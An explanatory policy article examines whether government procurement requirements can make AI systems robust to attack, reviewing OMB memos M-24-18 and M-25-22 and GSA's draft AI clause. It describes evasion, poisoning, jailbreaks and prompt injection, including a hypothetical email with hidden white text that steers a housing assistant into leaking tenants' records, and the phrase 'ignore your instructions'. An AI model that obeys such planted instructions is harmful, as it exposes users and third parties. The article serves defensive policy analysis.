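# Procurement requirements as a way to make AI systems robust to attack

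## What adversarial robustness is and how a purchase requirement works

Adversarial robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A purchase requirement is a condition that a vendor must meet to win or keep a contract. Governments and companies can refuse to buy an AI system, or to keep paying for it, unless the vendor tests it against attack. Security requirements like this long predate today's AI. The US Department of Defense published security guidance and requirements for computer systems in the 1980s. Researchers disagree about whether purchase requirements would make AI systems harder to attack.

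To measure a system's accuracy, a tester runs it on a sample of ordinary inputs and counts the share it handles correctly. To measure its robustness, the tester lets an attacker alter each input within stated limits and counts the share of inputs for which the system handles every permitted version correctly. This share is called robust accuracy. The permitted versions include the unaltered input, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and it can be far lower. An email filter that misjudges one message in a thousand is very accurate, but an attacker who finds that message can send it repeatedly.

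*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s taxonomy of attacks, describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. It reports that systems optimized for accuracy alone tend to do badly on robustness, and that robust systems may lose some accuracy. A buyer's request for a "robust" system is indefinite unless it describes the attacker, because a system can withstand someone who only types questions into it and still fail against someone who knows its internal parameters.

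Adversarial robustness is different from reliability under ordinary errors. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), give the example of automated braking software, which must cope with unexpected pedestrians and slick roads. Those conditions arise by chance, and engineers can estimate how often each occurs, whereas an attacker will choose a condition that the system handles badly. Spring and Bawa still think established software testing methods can cover both problems, because ordinary software also has rare, hard-to-reproduce failures and flaws that a few bytes of hostile input can trigger.

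Robustness is also distinct from the security of the servers a model runs on. Ordinary cybersecurity deals with attacks on those servers, such as a thief logging in with a stolen password. A request for information on AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) similarly distinguishes flaws in authentication or memory management from risks that come from the machine learning model inside the agent. The distinction matters to buyers because even a perfectly secure server will pass a hostile email to the model.

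### Four kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest final edition is from March 2025. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. The draft is open for comment until December 18. Four of the attacks in the 2025 edition matter most to a buyer.

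In an *evasion* attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Outside the laboratory, the methods are often cruder. ID.me, a face recognition service that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks.

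*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training, when the attacker plants or alters some of the data the model learns from. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from new mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt it so that later malicious messages would get through.

The other two attacks concern large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to prompts with text and often actions. A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In one example Vassilev and colleagues cite, a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word in plain English, but supplied the harmful information when the user drew the same word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

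In *prompt injection*, an attacker, who need not be a user, hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an email might include an instruction to forward certain messages to an inbox that the attacker controls. (The taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection; its broader term also covers users who type the overriding instruction themselves.) The attack works because LLMs receive instructions and data through the same channel, so they cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from text in an email. The user is usually the victim, so the buyer of an email assistant has a more direct interest in prompt injection than in jailbreaks.

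### Forms a requirement can take

A buyer who wants protection against these attacks can ask for it in several ways, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who does the checking | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the vendor | Nobody; the buyer reads the answer | At most a lower score in the bidding |
| Disclosure of test results | The vendor, or a tester it hires | The buyer decides; nothing is automatic |
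| Attestation | The vendor, which signs for itself | A false statement can cost it the contract and bring legal claims |
| Certification | An outside body | No certificate, so no sale to buyers who insist on one |
| Buyer's right to test | The buyer, or testers it appoints | Whatever remedy the contract provides |
| Pass mark in the contract | The buyer, or a tester both sides accept | Rejection, withheld payment or termination |

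A question is easy to ask and almost as easy to answer. A vendor that has tested only briefly can still say yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?" Disclosure is harder to satisfy because the vendor must have some results to show, though it still chooses which tests to run and may choose ones its product passes. An attestation, the vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement, adds no new checking. Its force is legal, and the person signing for the company will probably want to know whether the claim is true first.

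Certification is a finding by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The vendor doesn't judge its own compliance, and many buyers can rely on one certificate. But the certifier checks only what the standard covers, which may be the vendor's paperwork and procedures rather than the behaviour of its model under attack. A certificate also describes only the version the certifier examined, and AI vendors change their models often.

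The right to test lets a buyer attack the product it is going to use. The usual method is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to test it. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, recommends that the federal government require independent parties to red team high-risk AI systems before agencies acquire them, and again during adoption and use. Few small buyers could do this testing themselves, but some can get help. Spring and Bawa write that CISA offers security testing to federal and non-federal partners and had begun to receive requests to test LLMs. The right to test achieves little more than asking the vendor a question if the buyer never uses it or has no remedy when the product fails.

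A pass mark sets a result that the system must reach, such as a maximum share of attacks that succeed, and makes payment depend on it. This can be the strongest form of requirement, but only if the test is good. A vendor can pass a test made up of old, public attacks by training its model on them. A buyer with a good red team and the right to terminate the contract may well get a more robust system than a buyer with a strict pass mark on an outdated test. Buyers can also combine forms by asking for an attestation with the bid and keeping the right to test afterwards.

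### The chain from request to product

Any of these forms improves robustness only if the buyer asks, the vendor tests, the tests find weaknesses, the vendor fixes them, and the fix reaches the product that others buy. The last step is spillover, the effect of one buyer's requirement on products sold to other buyers, and it accounts for much of the interest in procurement as a policy tool. To use an invented figure, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening, independently of the rest, all five would happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

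Suppose a city buys an AI assistant for its housing office. The assistant reads residents' emails, looks up the relevant case files and writes replies, which go out automatically when the matter is routine. The vendor is a small company that built the product on an LLM it rents from a large developer. Somebody then emails a complaint about a broken boiler. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the signature, to include in the reply the case notes of every other tenant in the building.

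Whether the city is ready for this message depends first on what it asked the vendor for. City purchasing offices know how to ask about encryption, passwords and uptime, and the vendor may answer them all very well. They may also ask how accurately the assistant sorts a sample of last year's mail, which contained no attacks. None of these questions tests how the assistant would handle the boiler complaint. A useful request would describe the attacker (anyone with an email account and no inside knowledge) and the outcomes the city cannot accept, such as the release of another tenant's records. This exposure is common in government. FDD (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that federal agencies process enormous amounts of public submissions and contractor documents, any of which could carry a phrase or invisible code that triggers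 a manipulated model to misbehave.

Even if the city writes a good requirement, the vendor still has to run tests that resemble the threat, and it has cheaper options. It could pass along the LLM developer's own test results, which cover the model but not the assistant, which can read case files and send mail. It could also run a public collection of known attacks, but that may not be enough. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are changed in response to the defence they meet. Tests can also focus too much on sophisticated attacks and miss simple ones. Among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, another group of researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of mathematical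 optimization. A good test of the housing assistant would include attacks by a patient expert and by a resident who simply writes "ignore your instructions".

Even honest tests may miss a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test. Poisoned models are especially hard to catch because they can behave normally until they meet a trigger that only the attacker knows, and researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive later safety training. There is also a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. So if the vendor's red team spends a week on the assistant and finds nothing, the city has only limited evidence that the assistant is secure. MITRE describes a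 system that has been through red teaming as "safer" only in the areas that the testers investigated. Testing is still worth paying for, because it can close off many routes of attack and make the rest take more effort than most people will bother with.

Suppose the testers find the white-text trick. The simplest repair is a filter that deletes white text, but the next attacker can use a tiny font instead. The vendor could add a second model that screens incoming mail for instructions, but attackers can fool detectors too. It could also ask for a model trained to rank its operator's instructions above anything in an email, but the model belongs to another company with its own priorities. None of the known defences gives full protection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection can succeed. For the housing office, that could mean letting the part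 of the assistant that reads mail see only the sender's own file, or having a clerk approve every reply. Both measures work even when an injection succeeds, but they make the product slower or less useful, and the city may have chosen this vendor because its assistant was quick. Repairs also need upkeep. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems, which fits poorly with a single test before purchase.

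The fix may make only the city's assistant safer. If the vendor restricted file access through a setting in the city's own installation, the next town to buy the product will get the default setting. If the vendor rewrote the standard version, every later customer benefits, including those that never asked about attacks. A change to the underlying model by the LLM developer would have a larger effect, since many products rest on the same few models and share their vulnerabilities. But the developer has no contract with the city and may never hear of the boiler complaint. The city also has little reason to push for a wider fix, because it paid to protect its own tenants' records, and repairing its own installation does that. Unless the contract requires the vendor to put the fix into the version it sells to everybody, whether other customers get it depends on what is convenient for the vendor,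 and above all on whether maintaining two versions costs more than improving one.

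## The main views on using procurement to make AI more robust

Writers hold roughly four views. Some want large buyers to set a minimum standard now instead of waiting for legislation. Others expect any such standard to produce documents but little security. Vendors' associations want the government to buy AI on much the same terms as private customers do. Supporters of liability or general regulation think purchasing is the wrong tool because purchasing requirements bind only companies that sell to the buyer. These groups overlap. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, has argued both for stronger AI purchasing rules and against one recent attempt to write them. Few of these writers were thinking mainly of deliberate attacks, so their arguments sometimes need adapting to apply to robustness.

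### Large buyers can set a floor

MITRE argues that a US administration could "immediately" use its existing powers to require red teaming before purchase. The executive branch decides what its agencies buy and vendors want the contracts, so the administration can demand independent tests without a new statute. MITRE proposed that the administration taking office in January 2025 preview the mandates within 100 days and direct agencies to start independent red teaming within six months, which is faster than Congress usually acts. Agencies would publish what they could of the results, and NIST would write standards that also covered relevant contractors.

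Getting a requirement into contracts quickly isn't enough to improve products, though. Agencies must also be able to tell a weak product from a strong one and be willing to reject the weak one, and vendors must find repair cheaper than losing the sale. MITRE says little about either condition. It writes that red teaming needs proper resources to be effective, but leaves funding out of the memo because the administration is already aware of the problem.

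In *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, a CDT report on responsible AI in general, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) explain why agencies should test AI systems before awarding a contract. An agency can in principle drop a poor vendor by declining to extend its contract, but leaving early can bring lawsuits and political trouble and can interrupt a service people depend on. The government also usually sends several formal notices before it ends a contract for poor performance. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues fear that agencies will put up with a failing AI system instead. Rejecting the product at the bidding stage is much less disruptive. Agencies already have the authority to run tests at that stage, but many neither ask for hands-on demonstrations nor require rigorous independent testing.

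The CDT report also quotes the legal scholar David Rubenstein, who expects that solicitations stressing ethical AI will show vendors what they must compete on. Solicitations that ask about attack testing could have the same effect, because a vendor that expects the question in every federal tender has a reason to prepare before any particular agency asks it.

The proposal closest to a real robustness requirement is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow's memo on the US Department of Defense. Before winning a contract, vendors would have to put their models through the department's benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scores. Some of the scores would measure how easily an attacker can manipulate the model, for example through data poisoning. The department's own specialists would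 do the red teaming, since they know classified threats that a vendor could not fully reproduce. The memo proposes an extra $10 million to build this capacity, which looks small given its own estimate that benchmarking advanced models can cost millions.

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) treat procurement as one of four market mechanisms that can govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They argue from other industries that vendors would respond to procurement requirements. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, is the largest single customer in the world, and its purchasing rules shape how suppliers design and test their products. Walmart and Apple impose standards on their suppliers for labour conditions and product quality. NASA's demands on its Apollo contractors led to advances in electronics and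 materials that later reached civilian products.

These examples show that a determined buyer can change what suppliers make, but they are weaker evidence that a government could do the same to an AI developer, since none involves an AI vendor hardening a model. NASA paid contractors to build things that hardly anyone else wanted, and it could test a valve against known temperatures and pressures. The developer of a popular LLM has millions of other customers and must withstand attackers who change their methods. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of compliance keeps some firms out of the market, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

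Legal scholars have also studied purchasing as a way of making policy, though the best-known article is more a warning than an endorsement. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that an agency that buys a machine learning system also buys the policy choices inside it, such as which errors matter most, and that these choices don't get the expert and public scrutiny that a formal rule would. How robust the system should be is one such choice. If the city in the earlier example does not say how often a hostile email may succeed in manipulating its housing assistant, the vendor will decide. In *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021), Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese are more hopeful, because an agency can write its own demands for disclosure and auditing into the contract.

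### Requirements may produce paperwork

The main reason to doubt all this comes from the economics of information security, a field the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson helped found. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. The economist George Akerlof described one of these incentives in his work on used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will not pay extra for a good one, and the owners of good cars stop selling.

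Invented figures show how this could work for AI. Suppose an ordinary AI assistant costs a vendor $100,000 to supply and is worth $110,000 to a buyer. Hardening it against attack costs another $40,000 and makes it worth $160,000, so everyone could gain from the hardened version. But if buyers cannot tell the two apart and believe that half the assistants on sale are hardened, they will pay at most the average value, $135,000, which is less than the $140,000 a hardened assistant costs to supply. Vendors stop hardening, buyers find this out, and the price falls to $110,000 or less.

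A buyer might ask for a certificate as evidence that a product is secure. Sceptics reply that the vendor usually pays the assessor and often chooses it. A laboratory that finds many faults will lose customers to one that finds few, so certificates become easy to get and stop distinguishing good products from bad. Anderson made this complaint about the laboratories that evaluate security products under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Paid-for seals can even mislead. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out.

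Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues write that US government agencies have too few people with the time or expertise to oversee AI vendors, so they rely heavily on the vendors to decide how to evaluate products and to carry out the evaluations. Vendors have also invoked trade secrets to keep agencies from releasing information that outside testers need. Vendors report on their own software's accessibility to disabled users by filling in a form. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services for federal use, is stricter and requires an independent assessor, but the vendor hires and pays that assessor. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues want standards and certificates for AI as well, but accept that perhaps no certification process can guarantee responsible AI.

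Red teaming has a similar problem, because the term covers so many activities. Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found little agreement on what a red team should look for, how it should work or what should happen to its findings. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". MITRE's memo nevertheless cites the paper among work that stresses the importance of red teaming. If a contract asks only for "red teaming", the vendor can comply by spending an afternoon trying offensive prompts on a chatbot.

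The paperwork argument is strongest against requirements that let vendors assess their own systems. It is weaker against the Defense Department proposal, in which the buyer's staff attack the model to test it, and against CDT's idea of having the government hire its own auditors under a separate contract. Both arrangements remove the assessor's reason to please the vendor. However, an agency that cannot judge an AI product may not be able to judge an auditor either.

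Anderson's reasoning also gives buyers a reason to look for a good test. In the invented example, hardening adds $50,000 of value at a cost of $40,000. A test that reliably identified hardened assistants would be worth having at any price below $10,000 a sale, and vendors who had hardened theirs would welcome it. So Anderson and MITRE both think that buyers currently know too little, but they disagree about whether buyers can learn more through a purchase requirement.

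### The government should buy AI as other customers do

In the summer of 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, asked for comments on a draft clause for contracts in which an LLM processes government data. Vendors' associations raised a different objection in response. They argued that the government wants the best commercial AI, and that vendors have designed their products and standard contracts for a much larger private market. Special terms would require special versions, extra reporting and more legal work. Vendors would then raise their prices or stop selling to the government, and the smallest would be the first to leave. The government would have fewer products to choose from, and perhaps worse ones.

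The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, warned that the draft would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI products and services" and pointed out that US law already directs agencies to prefer commercial products. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, had asked GSA in April for transparency standards that "do not dismantle the commercial framework". The Professional Services Council had also warned in March of reduced access to commercial AI (*PSC Urges Alignment with Commercial Practices in GSA’s Draft AI Terms*, 2026), but by August its chief executive was praising GSA for having listened (*PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments*, 2026).

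The most practical complaint is that the requirements are hard to meet for contractors that build on another company's model, as most federal contractors offering AI do. The June draft let them show that they had checked on the model's developer through either a flow-down, which is a contract term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, or a signed attestation from the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) calls both impracticable, because large LLM providers sell on standard terms that they do not negotiate and do not write attestations for individual customers. The draft also required a contractor to give 30 days' notice of a planned change to the model, and to report a change that weakened the model's safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it. A contractor may learn of such changes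 only when the developer publishes release notes, if it publishes any.

The Coalition would let contractors rely on documents that developers already publish. These include FedRAMP papers, certificates under ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes a company's security controls. This would save a great deal of work, but an agency would learn little about prompt injection, because these documents mostly describe how a company runs its servers and its staff. The Coalition also suggests that GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading model developers and publish a list of those that accept. This is better for robustness, because the government would be bargaining with the only companies that can retrain the models.

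Small firms also worry about the cost of compliance, which large vendors can spread over many contracts. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) describes its typical member as a company with fewer than ten developers, no in-house lawyer and no compliance staff. It cites the Defense Department's estimates for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's security programme for contractors. A small firm is estimated to spend about $6,000 a year to assess itself at the lowest level, and more than $100,000 over three years for an outside certificate at the next. For FedRAMP, the association quotes industry estimates of $250,000 to several million dollars, though these come from a company that sells compliance software.

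Open-source developers may have no contract with the vendor. They usually license their software "as is", so a contractor cannot impose new duties on them. The Association for Competitive Technology predicts that some would stop publishing models if doing so exposed them to federal contract terms, leaving the government more dependent on a few large companies. The Business Software Alliance objects that the draft's limits on foreign-developed components amount to a ban on open-source software, because nobody can trace where every contributor lives or which older models a new one was built from.

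These groups have a stake in the outcome and disagree about who should have to comply with the clause. The Coalition says that contractors cannot answer for the model. The Business Software Alliance wants the clause to apply only to LLM developers, and in a flexible form that relies on disclosure. The Association for Competitive Technology wants to exempt developers of open models who do not host them. Each request is reasonable on its own, but if GSA granted all three, a contractor that built its product on a free model could probably sell it to an agency without anyone in the supply chain promising anything about how the model behaves.

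Most of the objections concern data ownership, political neutrality and foreign components, but a few directly concern security. The draft counted "testing" among the activities that make someone an LLM developer. The Association for Competitive Technology fears that this would give outside researchers a developer's duties and discourage them from looking for flaws before a model is released, a problem that a short exemption would solve.

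The ownership terms could do more lasting damage, because they affect whether a repair made for the government reaches anyone else. Under the June draft, the government would own any customization made for it, and the vendor would need permission to reuse the work elsewhere. The vendor also could not use feedback containing government data to improve its product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that a vendor that found a defect while working for an agency could not use that knowledge to repair its commercial version. This may overstate the restriction, which covered feedback containing government data and not every lesson learned, but a cautious lawyer might well advise the vendor to leave the commercial version alone. The Business Software Alliance adds that vendors might build separate government versions to protect their ownership, and update them less often.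 Agencies would then have older software, although the rule was meant to make their AI safer, and other customers would not benefit.

The associations also dislike secret tests. GSA proposed to test models for truthfulness and political neutrality, and to reveal its methods only if it ended a contract over the result. The Business Software Alliance prefers widely available evaluation methods. Using such methods to test robustness would encourage vendors to train to the test. The Association for Competitive Technology recognises this danger and asks instead for a general description of the test when the parties sign the contract. A buyer testing robustness could likewise disclose the kind of attacker it has in mind but not the specific attacks.

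Civil liberties groups had different objections to GSA's earlier draft. In a joint letter, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) accused the administration of using federal purchasing to press AI companies into serving its political goals. They cited the president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's model Claude during a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Nearly a dozen agencies quickly complied. The March draft said that AI systems must not refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The groups thought this would force vendors to remove safeguards, even though the draft said that nobody had to retrain a model. They also objected to limits on human review of government data, which could keep a vendor from noticing that its system was malfunctioning.

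This letter is awkward for advocates of using purchasing power, especially because CDT is one of them. A government with enough buying power to make vendors add protections can also make vendors remove them, and it can do either as fast as MITRE hoped. Legislation is slower partly because more people have to agree to it.

### Liability and general regulation reach further

A fourth approach is to make whoever could have prevented the harm pay for it, and Anderson's 2001 paper contains some of the best evidence for this too. When American bank customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could almost never meet it, and British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud because they had reason to spend the money well, and their customers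 didn't have to inspect cash machines or write specifications for them.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Liability Changes Everything* (2003) that software companies will underinvest in security as long as other people bear the cost of insecurity. The White House adopted a version of this argument in its 2023 *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, which called for a law making software vendors liable when they fail to take reasonable care and limiting their ability to disclaim that liability by contract. The law would have placed responsibility on the company that sells the finished product, not on the open-source developer of a component in it. The strategy also proposed using federal purchasing power, so it did not treat procurement and liability as competing approaches. Congress had not passed the liability law when the Biden administration left office.

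Applied to AI, the argument has two parts. The first is that a federal contract cannot help the customers of a company that never sells to the government, or the non-government customers of a company that sells its hardened version only to agencies. A general law can help both groups. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems regardless of who buys them.

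The other part is about whose losses count. In the housing example, tenants have the most to lose from a leak of case notes, but they take no part in the purchase. The city will pay for enough security to protect itself, which may be much less than the tenants would want. If tenants could sue the vendor, it would take their losses into account even if the city had not considered them. Some scholars would go further for the gravest risks. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that the company responsible could not pay for it. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to catastrophe.

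Liability has weaknesses that purchasing does not. It usually acts after someone has been harmed, and the injured person has to find out what happened and prove it. If a hostile email makes the housing assistant leak records, the attacker is at fault but probably can't be found. The small vendor can blame the LLM developer, the developer can blame the vendor for connecting the model to case files, and both can blame the city for not checking replies before they went out. Moreira Tomei and colleagues list harm from hacked AI systems among the hard liability problems that insurance might help with, but they note that legal uncertainty makes the risk difficult for insurers to price.

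A court would also have to decide what reasonable care means when no known defence stops every attack. The lawyer Jim Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), suggests a legal minimum based on well-known product flaws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that follow good development practices. Someone would still have to list the flaws and practices. A buyer drafting a contract faces nearly the same task, so work done for one purpose could be used for the other. For example, if large buyers routinely demanded a certain test for prompt injection, a court might ask why a vendor had not run it.

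### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts, beginning with whether current rules require robustness at all. The dispute over the GSA draft was mostly about other subjects. If agencies seldom require vendors' systems to withstand attacks, the systems' failure to do so is weak evidence that such requirements don't work, and most of the burden that industry describes comes from other requirements.

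It matters to every camp whether anyone can specify and test robustness. MITRE and the Federation of American Scientists need a test that separates strong products from weak ones. Anderson's argument is much weaker if such a test exists and an honest party runs it. Supporters of liability also need such a test, or something close to it, before a court can find that a vendor was careless.

Governments have imposed security requirements on software, encryption products and defence contractors for decades, and that record can help with the dispute over paperwork. The useful evidence is whether vendors changed the products themselves, and whether those changes reached customers who had not asked for them. A long list of certified products would not settle the dispute, because both MITRE and Anderson would expect one.

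It is still unclear whether buyers have the power to insist on robust AI, and whether they want to. The associations say that contractors cannot influence the large model developers, while the civil liberties groups fear that the White House can do so too easily. Both could be right, because a president has far more leverage over a company than a small contractor does. But an agency under pressure to adopt AI quickly may accept a weak product even when it could have held out for a better one, and advocates of minimum purchasing requirements have to explain who would stop it.

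## What the US government requires of AI vendors

US civilian agencies have had three successive sets of rules for buying AI since 2024, and none has set a level of resistance to attack that a product must reach. The closest rule required some vendors to hand over red-teaming results, and it applied to new solicitations for eleven days. Defence law is more explicit about attacks, but Congress left the Department of Defense to write the requirements.

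Two of the civilian rules are memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. The memos bind agencies, so their terms apply to a vendor only when an agency writes them into a contract. The other civilian rule, the GSA clause, goes directly into the contract.

### M-24-18 and red-teaming results

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18) is dated September 24, 2024, and came out that October. Its red-teaming terms covered generative AI that an agency buys for general use across several offices, without being able to define every use beforehand. An example is a chatbot for the whole workforce.

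For these purchases, agencies had to include contract terms ensuring that vendors documented their testing before and after deployment. Vendors had to document "red-teaming results", including those from any outside testers, and the steps they had taken to fix the problems the tests revealed. The documentation had to be detailed enough for an agency to understand the technical basis of the conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results.

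This is a fairly good disclosure requirement, because the record of repairs would have shown an agency whether the vendor acted on its own findings. But bad results did not breach the contract. If a vendor's red team had taken control of its assistant in 40 of 100 attempts, the vendor could have complied in full by reporting the 40 successes and describing whatever it had done about them. Any pressure to do better would have come from agencies reading the results and choosing a different product.

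The memo also did not define the attacker. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results in nine categories of risk, including information about weapons, false statements, dangerous recommendations, privacy, copyright and toxic content. The category closest to deliberate attack was "information security violations". Most of the others describe bad output, regardless of who caused it. The list would have produced some evidence about jailbreaks, because a red team that tries to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot is testing for them. But the list gave vendors much less reason to test whether a document containing malicious instructions could take over an assistant that reads files.

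OMB named data poisoning as a risk that might arise when a vendor trains a model on an agency's data. It suggested that agencies consider asking for training logs so that they could verify or repeat the training if necessary.

Stricter testing terms applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to evaluate these systems with their own test data and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor. Vendors had to either give agencies enough access and time to test in real conditions or supply their own test results in enough detail to be verified. Contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested or what it found. Where practicable, agencies also had to ask vendors to report serious incidents within 72 hours or on a timetable suited to the incident's severity. OMB told agencies to consider terms that would make a vendor retrain a misbehaving model, or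 restore the previous version if a new one fell below standard.

These terms never mention attackers, but an agency could have turned them into a robustness requirement with little extra drafting, by adding hostile inputs to the test data and stating which outcomes it could not accept.

However, the red-teaming terms did not cover tools bought for one narrow task. They would not have applied to a federal version of the housing assistant described earlier, although it might well have counted as affecting rights. Both OMB memos also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

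The memo's timing means it provides almost no evidence about how vendors respond to red-teaming requirements. Contracts for AI affecting rights or safety had to comply by December 1, 2024, but the red-teaming terms applied only to solicitations issued, or contract options exercised, at least 180 days after the memo, starting on March 23, 2025. OMB rescinded the memo on April 3. Some agencies may have adopted the terms early, but the government-wide requirement was in force for less than two weeks.

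### M-25-22 and testing before award

The replacement was OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. It mentions red teaming only in a footnote, as an example of agencies' work on testing methods for general use, which the memo does not govern. It dropped the vendor's duty to supply red-teaming results, along with the record of repairs, the 72-hour incident reports and the mention of data poisoning.

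But OMB strengthened the requirement that agencies test products themselves. When agencies evaluate proposals for any AI within the memo's scope, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to learn what each product can and cannot do. M-24-18 had required agencies to compare products on an objective basis only when they bought general-purpose generative AI. The new rule is close to what Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues had asked for. OMB also suggested that agencies consider building test environments on their own networks.

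Testing after a contract award also became broader. Contracts must now let agencies monitor and evaluate AI regularly, for instance every quarter, whether or not the system affects rights or safety. Vendors must provide "the access and time necessary for agencies to complete independent evaluation", though an agency may let the vendor run the tests and report the results. Vendors should not have access to the data that agencies use in independent evaluations. This makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass them.

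The memo's instruction that test data should be "as similar as possible" to what the system will meet in use is poorly suited to testing robustness. An agency that followed it literally might test an email assistant on no attacks at all, like the city with its sample of last year's mail. A careful official could read the instruction as including attacks, since some hostile mail will eventually arrive, but the memo doesn't require that reading.

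OMB also narrowed the protection for agencies that share test results. Under M-24-18, a contract could not prohibit an agency from disclosing them. M-25-22 protects disclosure only within the federal government. An agency that discovers a weakness can warn other federal agencies, but a contract may prevent it from warning a city or a hospital that uses the same product. Those buyers would then depend on the vendor to fix the version it sells to everyone.

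The memo encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to use payment incentives based on measured results. A contract could therefore set a maximum attack success rate, meaning the share of attack attempts, under stated conditions, that achieve the attacker's goal. For "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is the main basis for decisions about someone's housing or benefits, contracts must also support the minimum risk practices in a companion memo, M-25-21, which include testing before deployment. It is up to each agency to make these standards, incentives and tests account for attackers.

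M-25-22's contract terms had their own 180-day delay, so they applied to solicitations starting September 30, 2025. For nearly six months before that, new solicitations fell under neither memo's terms.

### The GSA contract clause

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies can order from on pre-negotiated terms. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft AI clause in connection with Refresh 31, one of its periodic updates to the Schedule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Within three weeks, GSA had postponed the clause to the next refresh and extended the comment period, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

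The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to test a system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time, with benchmarks it chose. The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces to run those benchmarks automatically on the live product. This wording suited testing for prompt injection because it covered the files and tools connected to the model as well as the model itself.

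The draft allowed the government to keep its methods secret. The government could share its results with the contractor to support repairs, but it was not required to. If it withheld them, the contractor would be unable to fix a weakness that the government had already found.

GSA published a narrower draft on June 17 that limited the clause to large language models, leaving out face recognition and other classifiers that are exposed to evasion attacks. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several new protections for contractors, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a right to written notice and a chance to correct a failure before termination for cause. The right to notice and correction could help robustness, because a vendor that knows what failed and can still keep its contract has a good reason to fix the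 problem.

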